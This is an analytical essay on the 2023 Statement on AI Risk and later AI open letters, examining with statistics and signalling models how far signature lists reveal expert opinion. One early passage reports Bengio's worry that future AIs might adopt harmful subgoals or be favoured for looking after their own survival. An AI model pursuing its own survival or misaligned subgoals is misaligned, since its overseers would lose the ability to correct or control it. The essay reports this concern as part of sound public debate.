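# What signed statements on AI risk show about expert opinion

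## The 2023 extinction statement and what people infer from it

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence public statement about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) for their work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People still cite the statement as proof of what experts think about AI. Whether a list of signatories can prove this depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss.

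The worry behind the sentence is mostly about future systems. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, summarises an account of Bengio's reasoning that the Center published shortly before the release. Bengio expected AIs to become able to pursue goals by acting in the real world, and saw four ways in which those goals could clash with human interests. Someone might order an AI to do harm, its designers might specify its goal badly, it might adopt a harmful subgoal on the way to a harmless goal, or something like evolutionary pressure might favour AIs that look after their own survival. Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), in The New York Times, reports that sceptics thought the technology too immature to pose such risks and were more concerned about present faults such as bias and wrong answers. Yann LeCun,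 who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

In a preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the organisers said they wanted to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In the technical sense, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher may worry about extinction and suspect that colleagues do too, yet keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. A public list of names lets such researchers see who shares their concern. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He called the statement a "coming-out"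 for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter. Hendrycks said that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or about remedies, and that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message.

### How the Center gathered the names

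The Center first showed the text to a few prominent AI experts, including Hinton. According to Roose, it then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed it. Other people could sign through a form on the website, but the organisers published only the names they judged notable enough, so the list doesn't show how many people agreed.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists most signatories under one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The day after its release, it had about 375 signatories, about 160 of them AI scientists. By October 2024 it had about 690, about 310 of them AI scientists. AI scientists were a little under half of the list both times. These figures come from counting the names, because the page gives no total.

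The labels are rough. Hassabis and Amodei are listed as "AI scientists" and Altman as an "other notable figure", which makes sense if the label follows a person's research career. But Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, is also listed as an "other notable figure", while a director of marketing science at Meta is listed as an "AI scientist". The Center does not explain on the page how it assigned the labels. The claim that "310 AI scientists signed" therefore relies on the organisers' sorting.

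### From the sentence to the headline

The Center for AI Safety was the first to claim more than is in the statement's single sentence. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" and described a historic coalition of AI experts and scholars from other fields "establishing" extinction from future AI as "one of the world's most important problems". A week later, the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* repeated the claim almost word for word and added that the signers came from more than two dozen countries.

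"Establishing" is a strong word for a few hundred people agreeing that a risk deserves priority. Their agreement could be good evidence that it does, but only if they were in a position to know. "On scale with" also changes the comparison with nuclear war. The statement places AI risk on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, while the headline describes the two risks as similar in size. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is improbable but badly neglected could accept the first claim and reject the second.

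Journalists differed on who had signed the statement and what it said. The New York Times called the signers "industry leaders" in its headline, DW called them "executives", and the Los Angeles Times called them "AI leaders" in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Roose described the more than 350 signers as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI, although they also included philosophers, physicists and the musician Grimes. One news report, *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, said the signers wrote that AI could create "as high a risk" of killing off humankind as nuclear war. *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, from the Australian broadcaster ABC, described the biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison". DW was more careful, pointing out that the statement doesn't specify what the risks are,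 how severe they are, how to reduce them or who should do so.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". The president of the European Commission quoted it in full in a State of the Union address. In *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety took credit for moving extinction risk into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can raise in public without seeming eccentric.

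The same two readings persisted in 2026. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, opens *Superintelligent AI* with the line "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This is close to the Center's 2023 headline, with "top experts" in place of "top AI scientists". *Doomsday tech* (2026), a September article by the news agency AFP in Digital Journal, stayed closer to the statement's text. It reported that hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures had asked the world to treat the issue as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. AFP's version is about how much attention the risk deserves, while ControlAI's is about how large the risk is.

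### Six steps from signatures to expert opinion

The usual argument is short: many experts signed, so experts believe that AI might cause human extinction. Spelled out, it has six steps.

1. The names are genuine. Everyone on the list agreed to be there.
2. The signers are typical of the field. AI researchers who did not sign think roughly what the signers think.
3. A signature shows belief. People signed because they held the view, and not mainly to oblige a colleague, attract publicity or help a cause along.
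4. The belief is the one readers take it to be. This can fail even with a sincere signer: Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed and later wrote that he had not focused on the word "extinction", and interviews with signers of another AI letter turned up a similar looseness between text and motive.
5. The judgements are independent. If 300 people each worked through the question, their agreement is worth far more than if 290 of them trusted the other ten.
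6. The signers are expert in the matter. Someone may know a great deal about training neural networks and have no special skill at judging how likely a technology is to end civilisation.

The conclusion that some leading AI scientists regard extinction from AI as a priority requires the first, third and fourth steps. The claim that AI researchers in general think so also requires the second. Treating the list of signatories as a reason to believe the danger is real requires the fifth and sixth as well. Much of the dispute over the statement is between people who defend the weakest of these conclusions and people who attack the strongest, each assuming that the other is discussing the same one.

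### Are the names genuine?

This step is the easiest to check, and it has failed in at least one case. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published an open letter known as the pause letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

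False names appeared on the list almost immediately. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that the list included Chinese President Xi Jinping and LeCun, who said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of an early version. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute confirmed that both signatures were fake and that the Institute had removed them and tightened its vetting, but Altman's name then reappeared. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that people had "maliciously" added names. It also says that the Institute had improved its process and that all the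 signatories at the top of the list were now genuine, but it does not give that assurance for the whole list.

A handful of forgeries mattered, even in a total that later passed 30,000, because readers do not weigh names equally. Altman's supposed signature was news because he appeared to be asking his own company to stop work, and unknown engineers would not have had that effect, however many signed.

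The Center released its statement two months after the pause letter and could learn from that letter's forged signatures. In its press release, it said it had verified signatories by email confirmation or personal contact, and anyone who used the web form had to answer a verification email. An email check shows only that someone with access to an address approved the signature, but that is enough to stop a stranger from typing in the name of a head of state. Well-known people are also likely to notice and deny a forged signature. LeCun disowned the pause letter within days. The well-known signers of the extinction statement have had three and a half years to do the same, and no comparable forgery has come to light. Forged signatures of lesser-known people are more likely to go unnoticed, but ten among 690 would be an error of about 1.4 per cent.

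So the first step holds for the extinction statement, though a signature only records what a person agreed to on the day they signed. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* still listed Mustafa Suleyman as head of Inflection AI, which he had left for Microsoft in 2024, and still included the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had died. Someone who writes in 2026 about what the signers "say" is mostly reporting what they agreed to in 2023.

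Later organisers have taken more care with signatures or collected different kinds of signers. The Future of Life Institute now says that it verifies signatures on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has its staff review them. It marks signers as "verified" if it has contacted them directly or they have announced their signature in public. In October 2025 it released a one-sentence statement against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The statement had more than 50,000 signers when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it, and the Institute has since counted 134,015. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists organisations on its front page, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. For the pause letter, the count in the table comes from the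 Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, and the remarks on company leaders draw on an explainer, *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

| Text | Form and length | Demand | Verification | Kind of signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Letter of several paragraphs | Six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4, by government order if necessary | Weak at first, with false names at the top; tightened later | 31,810 people, including Bengio and Elon Musk; few from the leading AI companies |
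| Extinction statement, May 2023 | One sentence, 22 words | None beyond making the risk a global priority | Email confirmation or personal contact | About 690 people by October 2024: AI scientists, company heads, other public figures |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | One sentence, 30 words | Ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | The Institute's usual checks: email, filters, staff review | 134,015 people, including Hinton and Bengio; no heads of AI companies as of October 2025 |
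| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Declaration | Keeping humans in charge of AI | Organisations appear by name and logo | About 40 organisations: unions, religious bodies, campaign groups |

Who signed varied with what each text asked for. Company heads signed the one text that asked nothing definite of them and, Musk aside, did not sign the pause letter or the superintelligence statement. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) recalled the complaint with some amusement when he signed the 22-word extinction statement. Hinton had been holding back from criticising any company while Google employed him, and he left Google the month the extinction statement appeared. His absence from the pause letter in March was therefore poor evidence of what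 he believed at the time. Even when the signatures are genuine, a list of them can give a misleading picture of opinion, because so much besides opinion affects who signs.

### Self-selection, denominators and likelihood ratios

Three terms from statistics make the remaining steps easier to discuss.

Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to be counted, for reasons that may be tied to their opinion. For example, a diner who had a bad meal is more likely to write an online review than one who had an adequate meal. A list of signatories is an extreme case because it can't record disagreement. People who think the statement is false and people who never heard of it are both absent from the list, so readers can't tell them apart. In a survey, researchers are asked directly and can answer "no", but some ignore the invitation, which causes a similar problem.

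News reports on the extinction statement gave the number of signatories but not the denominator, which is the number of people who could have signed. Three hundred signatures would be a large majority of 400 people but only 1% of 30,000. Even sympathetic readers had to guess at the denominator. In a discussion thread on the day of the release, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, one person was surprised that Musk had not signed. Others wondered whether the organisers had failed to reach him or had chosen not to ask, and somebody else asked whether Meta's absence reflected opinion, company policy or just the limits of the organisers' contacts.

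The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If nine people in ten carry an umbrella on wet days and three in ten on dry days, then the sight of one umbrella has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of rain. The ratio tells a reader how far to move:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

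A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however impressive the evidence looks.

Hundreds of genuine signatures from AI scientists can be very weak evidence of what most of the field believes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 30,000 AI researchers, and either 60 per cent or only 10 per cent of them agree with the extinction statement. An organiser who wants 300 names must persuade one in 60 of 18,000 sympathisers in the first case, or one in ten of 3,000 in the second. The second task is harder, but a well-connected organiser might manage either. If the chance of success is 95 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. A reader who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should, on seeing the 300 signatures, raise the probability that a majority agrees from 50 per cent to about 54 per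 cent.

The same list can give an enormous ratio for a different claim. A list headed by Hinton and Bengio would be very hard to explain if no leading AI scientist took extinction seriously. The low ratio in the worked example also depends on the assumption that sympathisers were easy to find. If the Center had written to 320 randomly chosen researchers and 300 had signed, the case for a majority would be overwhelming. The same 300 signatures would look more like a sign of reluctance if the Center had needed to approach 20,000 researchers to get them.

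## Who was asked and who declined

Calculating a response rate from the list would require knowing how many people the Center for AI Safety invited and how many of them refused, but neither number is in its press release or on the page that hosts the statement. The Center drew attention to refusals at only one company, Meta. In its press release, it counted executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Reuters' *What artificial intelligence can do to humans* quotes Hendrycks as saying, "We asked many Meta employees to sign."

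That answers a question people raised on the day of the release, whether Meta was missing only because the organisers had no contacts there. It doesn't show what share of those asked signed, because "many" could mean 20 people or 500. By October 2024 the list included two Meta employees, a research scientist and the director of marketing science. They would be 10 per cent of 20 people or 0.4 per cent of 500, and either may have found the web form without an invitation.

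The Center may not have a reliable count of how many people were asked to sign, because the text spread through AI companies before the release and through a public web form afterward. Nobody can count the people who saw the statement through a colleague and didn't sign it.

### What a missing name can mean

A researcher whose name is not on the list may

- never have received an invitation;
- have received one and missed it, or signed and then overlooked the verification email;
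- have an employer that forbids public statements, or a job that makes them awkward;
- refuse to sign petitions of any kind;
- worry about AI but object to the wording, for instance to the comparison with nuclear war;
- think the statement is wrong.

And because the Center left out names it didn't judge notable, some of the people missing from this particular list did sign.

Three well-known people who didn't sign show how little a missing name reveals about someone's views. LeCun disagreed publicly. Mobile World Live reported that he had recently tweeted that the "most common reaction" of AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom" was "face palming". His tweet also made a claim about most of the field without giving a denominator. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, was missing too, as The Decoder's *Existential risk* pointed out, although he had just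 told the US Senate that AI research and AI companies needed more regulation. Fortune noted that Musk hadn't signed either, although he had signed the more demanding pause letter. Treating absence as disagreement would wrongly group Marcus and Musk with LeCun, and most of the field has made no comparable public statement that would correct such a mistake.

Some people agree with a statement but don't want to sign it publicly, and a more recent statement gives an idea of how many. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers. Unlike the Center, the organisers let people sign anonymously. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*,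 a plain-text copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, of whom 267, nearly one in four, were anonymous. The share might be lower for the extinction statement, which asked nothing of anyone's employer, and some of the 267 might have given their names if that had been the only way to sign.

A short equation shows why nobody can work back from the gaps to opinion. Let *a* be the share of the field that agrees with a statement, and *r* the chance that someone who agrees ends up on the list. If nobody signs against their own opinion, the share of the field that signs is

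s = a × r

A reader who knows the size of the field can work out what share of it signed a statement, but not what share agrees with it. If 1.55 per cent signed, then perhaps 60 per cent of the field agrees and 2.6 per cent of those people signed, or perhaps 10 per cent agrees and 15.5 per cent of them signed. Disagreement lowers the share that signed, but so does anything that keeps people who agree from signing, such as never being asked, missing the email, having a cautious employer, disliking petitions or quibbling with the wording.

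### The same 350 names from two different fields

Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers, and either 10 per cent of them (2,000 people) or 60 per cent (12,000) agree with a statement. In either case, an organiser writes to 500 researchers she already knows to be sympathetic, and 70 per cent sign.

The organiser gets 350 names whether 10 per cent or 60 per cent of the field sympathises, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the list should not change a reader's view of the field. Strictly, the ratio is slightly above 1, because 500 known sympathisers are easier to find among 12,000 than among 2,000, but people who campaign on an issue tend to know others who care about it, whatever everyone else thinks. Even if all 350 signatures are genuine and sincere and come from distinguished people, the count is almost no evidence of opinion in the field, because the organiser largely determined it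 when she chose whom to write to.

Suppose she sends the same 500 emails to people drawn at random from the whole field. If 10 per cent of the field agrees with her, about 50 of the recipients will too; if 60 per cent does, about 300 will. If 70 per cent of those who agree sign, she gets about 35 names in the 10 per cent field and 210 in the 60 per cent field. Both lists are shorter than her original one and would make a less impressive headline, but a reader who knew roughly what share of sympathisers sign could tell which field either list came from.

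In an open call, by contrast, the organiser puts the statement on a website, and the number of signatures depends on what share of sympathisers hear about it and bother to sign. She can't know that share in advance. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent, with each doubling equally likely, so that a turnout between 2 and 4 per cent is as probable as one between 10 and 20 per cent.

On these assumptions, the 10 per cent field yields between 20 and 600 names, and the 60 per cent field between 120 and 3,600. A total below 120 could only come from the 10 per cent field, and a total above 600 only from the 60 per cent field. For any total in between, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A list of 350 names, for example, needs a turnout of 17.5 per cent among 2,000 sympathisers or 2.9 per cent among 12,000, and nothing in the example makes either turnout more likely. An open call becomes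 informative once the count is too large for the smaller group of sympathisers to supply. The pause letter's 31,810 signatures don't meet this condition, because the letter was also open to the very large number of people outside AI research.

She could also invite all 20,000. She would then know who had been invited, but she would still have to interpret the silence of those who didn't sign. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers, sent two reminders and had a response rate of 7.6 per cent. If sympathisers signed at that rate, the 10 per cent field would produce about 150 signatures and the 60 per cent field about 910. A total of 350 would fall between them, and readers could keep disputing whether sympathisers are more likely to sign a statement than researchers are to answer a survey.

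Adding a second button, for declining, would settle most of that argument. If 7.6 per cent of everyone answered, the petition would get about 152 signatures and 1,368 refusals in the field where 10 per cent agree, and 912 signatures and 608 refusals in the field where 60 per cent agree. The first field would produce the same split as the second only if people who agree were 13.5 times as likely to answer as people who don't. But a petition with a "no" button is a survey, so the people who ignore it can still skew the result.

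| How the organiser recruits | Names if 10% agree | Names if 60% agree | What 350 names would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to 500 known sympathisers; 70% sign | 350 | 350 | Almost nothing about the field |
| Open call; 1–30% of sympathisers sign | 20–600 | 120–3,600 | Nothing that separates the two cases |
| Writes to 500 people at random; 70% of those who agree sign | 35 | 210 | Agreement well above 60% |
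| Writes to everyone; 7.6% answer, yes or no | 152, with 1,368 refusals | 912, with 608 refusals | About 23% agree, if both sides answer equally often |

The Center for AI Safety first sought signatures for the extinction statement from something like its own list of contacts. After releasing the statement, it opened signing to the public, and it screened signatories for notability. It looked beyond known sympathisers, since it asked "many" people at Meta to sign, but those invitations don't make the number of signatures more informative unless we know how many people declined.

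### The least that the list proves

If the signers are sincere, the share of a field that agrees with a statement is at least as large as the share that signed it. The Center for AI Safety had labelled 310 signers as AI scientists by October 2024. The minimum share they establish depends on who counts as part of the field.

One candidate is the group of roughly 20,000 authors at six top AI venues, which was also the population for a large survey in 2023. The minimum is then 310 / 20,000, or about 1.6 per cent. A much wider candidate is the group of 165,226 people who, O'Donovan and colleagues found, had written AI-related papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. The minimum is then 310 / 165,226, or about 0.19 per cent. This wider group includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, so many of its members are not the people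 readers picture when they hear "AI experts".

Neither figure is exact. Some of the 310 belong to neither group, probably including the marketing director. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's sign-up form has a box marked "I am an AI scientist", so some of the labels may have come from the signers themselves. But some of the signers whose names the Center left out were presumably AI researchers. Even if 60 of the 310 didn't belong, the minimums would only fall to 1.25 and 0.15 per cent.

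Even LeCun could accept that 1.6 per cent of AI researchers agree with the statement. The list doesn't set a useful maximum either. On its own it is consistent with any figure up to 100 per cent, and excluding LeCun from a field of 20,000 lowers that only to 99.995 per cent. A sceptic who claims that 98 per cent of AI researchers declined to sign is making the Center's mistake in reverse, since many of them may not have been invited.

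Signature counts give a more useful minimum level of support when the population is small. The copy of the Pacing the Frontier list shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dividing these counts by each company's headcount would give the proportion of staff who signed. Meta is much larger than Anthropic, so a far smaller share of its staff signed. The difference may reflect staff opinion, but it may also reflect managers' attitudes or how many colleagues were sharing the link.

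### Five of the seven textbook authors

The best remedy for a missing denominator is a fixed list of experts, defined by a rule chosen before looking at who signed. If 40 of the 100 people on such a list sign, at least 40 per cent agree, and a reader can ask the other 60.

The Center's press release named Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig among the notable signers and credited them with the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. It described Ian Goodfellow and Bengio as "two authors" of the standard textbook on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It described Andrew Barto as "an author" of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

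The change in wording from "the authors" to "two authors" to "an author" is accurate and easy to miss. The deep learning book has a third author, Aaron Courville, and the reinforcement learning book has a second, Richard Sutton. Neither was among the roughly 690 names on the list in October 2024, so five of the seven authors had signed.

Courville and Sutton could be missing for any of the usual reasons. *Aaron Courville*, a profile from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, places him at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works. Mila's chief executive signed as well. Courville had very probably heard of the statement, but that doesn't show what he thought of it.

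Five out of seven is a far better minimum than 1.6 per cent for these seven people, but they are not a reliable sample of leading researchers, because the Center wrote its press release after it knew who had signed. It could have chosen categories in which most people had signed, and it had little reason to publicize one in which only one person in ten had.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that only 30 per cent of leading researchers would sign. If someone names seven of them in advance, the chance that at least five sign is about 2.9 per cent. If 60 per cent would sign, the chance is about 42 per cent. At least five signatures from seven researchers chosen in advance would therefore be strong evidence for the 60 per cent figure over the 30 per cent figure, with a likelihood ratio of about 15.

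Now suppose a press officer looks through 30 separate groups of seven and reports one in which at least five people signed. She is almost certain to find such a group if 60 per cent of leading researchers would sign, but she still has a 58 per cent chance if only 30 per cent would. The likelihood ratio drops from about 15 to about 1.7, even though the press release makes the same true statement.

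Thirty is not a large number of groups for AI, which has plenty of prizes, societies, conferences and rankings. The press release shows how flexible the categories can be. It mentions "the top two most cited computer scientists", Hinton and Bengio. Two is an odd cut-off, since rankings usually run to ten or a hundred, and someone who chooses it after seeing the names can stop just before the first person who didn't sign. The press release also mentions three Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman, who won for his work in cryptography. Two of the three people who won for neural networks signed, but only a handful of the several dozen living winners did.

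Critics can also choose textbooks that support their view. Dan Jurafsky and James Martin wrote the best-known textbook on language processing, and Richard Szeliski wrote a standard one on computer vision. None of the three was on the list in October 2024. If they are added to the seven, five out of ten textbook authors signed, and if only these three are counted, none did.

A better rule is one that somebody else made for another purpose, because the person doing the counting can't adjust it. It could cover the fellows of an academic society, or everyone who chaired a major AI conference over a given ten years. Project Steve, a campaign in defence of teaching evolution, selected by first name and accepted only scientists called Steve or a variant of it. The organisers would invite everyone the rule covers and publish how many signed, how many declined and how many never answered.

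### Does it matter, when the signers are so eminent?

Defenders of the statement can reply that the signers' standing matters more than their number. Hinton and Bengio did as much as anyone to make modern AI possible. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, as did David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. If these people think extinction deserves the world's attention, defenders could argue, it shouldn't matter how many thousands of less distinguished researchers kept quiet.

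A few names are enough to show that some of the most accomplished people in AI take this risk seriously. But "experts believe" is a claim about a group, even if the group includes only eminent experts. If that group is the hundred most accomplished researchers, a reader needs to know how many of them signed, how many refused and how many the Center never asked. LeCun, who would surely be one of the hundred, is not on the list, and neither is Andrew Ng, whose online courses introduced a large part of the field to machine learning.

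The organisers' preference for notable names also guaranteed an eminent list. If 1,000 of a field's 20,000 researchers are eminent, and 10 per cent of both the eminent and the obscure agree with a statement, then 100 eminent researchers and 1,900 obscure ones agree with it. An organiser who publishes only the eminent names can produce an impressive list of up to 100 people, even though eminent researchers in this field are no more likely to agree than obscure ones.

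The three winners of the Turing Award for neural networks are the only eminent group in which we know why a name is missing. The award committee chose them years before the statement existed. Two of them signed, and the third made his disagreement public. Treating them as a random sample of leading researchers is generous, but on that assumption, two signatures out of three would be 16 times as likely if 60 per cent of leading researchers agreed as if 10 per cent did, and only about 2.3 times as likely as if 30 per cent did. This is good evidence against the claim that hardly any leading researchers share the worry, but weak evidence that most do.

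## What signing costs and what a signature reveals

A signature is good evidence of belief only if people without the belief would rarely sign. That depends on what they would lose and gain by signing. Readers would need to know whether the signers meant it even if the Center for AI Safety had invited every AI researcher and published every refusal.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one without knowing how able she is. If an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and a less able Sally would hate it, the company can ask her, because she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job is better paid and nobody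 can easily monitor her work, she will say she is able whether or not she is, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

Most speakers have some reason to exaggerate, but only a limited one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert whose interests differ somewhat from those of the person taking the advice. In this model, the expert can credibly report only a range, and the advice can be more informative the closer the two sides' interests are.

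*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides (Wolitzky 2024), gives the equations for a simple version. Suppose an adviser knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and wants the government to respond as if it were 0.1 worse than it is. The government can't trust an exact figure, because the adviser would inflate it. It can trust the adviser to say whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and it would respond with the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that the danger is 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser tells the truth. If the adviser wanted to add 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work and the government would learn nothing.

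A costly signal is an act that reveals a belief or other hidden trait because people without that trait would rarely find the act worth its cost. The classic account is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, and the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education would raise anyone's pay by 1, but it would cost the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive workers 0.75, so only the more productive workers get it. The employer can then tell the workers apart, even though education hasn't made anyone more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

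Signing an online statement takes a minute. Ginzburg, an economist who has modelled online petitions, calls the time and effort of signing one "usually negligible". But Spence counted psychic costs as well as money, and most people dislike putting their name to something they think is false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes a continuum from cheap talk to communication in which people can withhold information but can't lie, and a signature falls somewhere between the two.

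### A model of the decision to sign

Suppose that someone who is asked to sign does so when

conviction + social benefit > cost

Conviction is how much a person wants to endorse the statement because they believe it. Social benefit includes publicity, the approval of colleagues and the pleasure of appearing next to famous names. Cost includes ridicule, trouble with an employer and the discomfort of causing a fuss.

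In an example with invented numbers, believers have a conviction of 3 and doubters have a conviction of 0. Each person also has a net cost of signing, which is the cost minus the social benefit, and in both groups it is spread evenly between −3 and 7. A person with a negative net cost gains from signing whatever they believe. People sign if their net cost is below their conviction, so 60 per cent of believers and 30 per cent of doubters sign.

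A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 60 / 30, or 2, in favour of belief. A refusal has a ratio of 40 / 70, or about 0.57. A reader who thought a researcher equally likely to be a believer or a doubter should put the chance of belief at 67 per cent after a signature and 36 per cent after a refusal.

The evidence is weak because belief makes no difference to most people's decision. Of every 100 people asked, 30 would sign and 40 would refuse whatever they believed, so belief decides the matter for only the other 30. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) found a similar division among protesters and concluded that a sensible political leader discounts the size of a crowd for the people who would have come anyway. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) extended this kind of model to petitions and found that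 a cost of taking part can make the turnout more credible.

The invented numbers show why. If signing becomes more costly for everyone by an amount *k*, then (6 − *k*) / 10 of believers and (3 − *k*) / 10 of doubters sign, and the likelihood ratio of a signature is

(6 − *k*) / (3 − *k*)

If signing becomes harder by 2 (*k* = 2), 40 per cent of believers and 10 per cent of doubters sign, so the ratio rises from 2 to 4. The added difficulty is the same for both groups, but some believers are convinced enough to sign anyway. If signing becomes easier by 2, the shares are 80 and 50 per cent and the ratio falls to 1.6.

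### What different signers risk

Signing is much riskier for some people than for others. A tenured professor may face some mockery but is hard to dismiss. A junior researcher needs references and a job, perhaps from people who find talk of extinction embarrassing. For a company employee, the risk depends largely on what the boss thinks. The extinction statement circulated inside AI companies whose chief executives signed it, so their staff had little to fear from signing and might even have pleased their bosses. The two Meta employees on the list did not have that protection. The risk to chief executives is the hardest to judge, because a public warning could either help or hurt their business.

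The table puts invented values of *k* on these situations.

| Signer | Extra cost *k* | Believers who sign | Doubters who sign | Ratio for a signature | Ratio for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | 0 | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Junior researcher looking for a job | 2 | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Employee whose chief executive signed | −2 | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Employee whose chief executive did not sign | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
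| Chief executive who expects good publicity | −3 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Chief executive who expects to lose business | 2.5 | 35% | 5% | 7 | 0.68 |

On these figures, an unknown postdoc's signature is better evidence of conviction than a famous professor's, although newspapers will print only the professor's name. The professor may still be the better judge of AI. For the chief executives, the ratio could be 1.5 if they expected to gain by signing, or 7 if they expected to lose. Critics and defenders of the statement have argued about which they expected since the day it appeared.

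### Did the executives sign for publicity?

One version of the charge is that fear helps sell AI. The Los Angeles Times recalled a column from March 2023 in which Brian Merchant described "apocalyptic doomsaying" as good marketing for a chief executive like Altman. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) cites a later column in which Merchant argued that OpenAI's future probably depended on large corporate customers, who would be keener to buy if they thought they couldn't survive the coming upheaval without AI.

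Another version comes from the tech writer Alex Kantrowitz, who speculated that the media campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for more regulation. The Los Angeles Times added that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then got a say when legislators wrote the laws. Altman had an obvious interest in regulation. He had just asked the Senate to regulate AI, and Roose reports that he supported requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a government licence. An established company can afford the lawyers for that more easily than a start-up can.

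Salon also quotes the TechCrunch journalist Natasha Lomas, who thought the executives were much happier to talk together about existential risk than about the harms their products were already causing.

If the charge is right, the executives are like Sally when the demanding job pays more, because they want the public to be impressed by AI whether or not it is dangerous. Wolitzky explains that cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker always wants the same response. Similar charges are often made against other collective actions. Ekmekci and Lauermann point out that politicians often dismiss protesters as paid, which implies that the size of the crowd is unrelated to what its members know.

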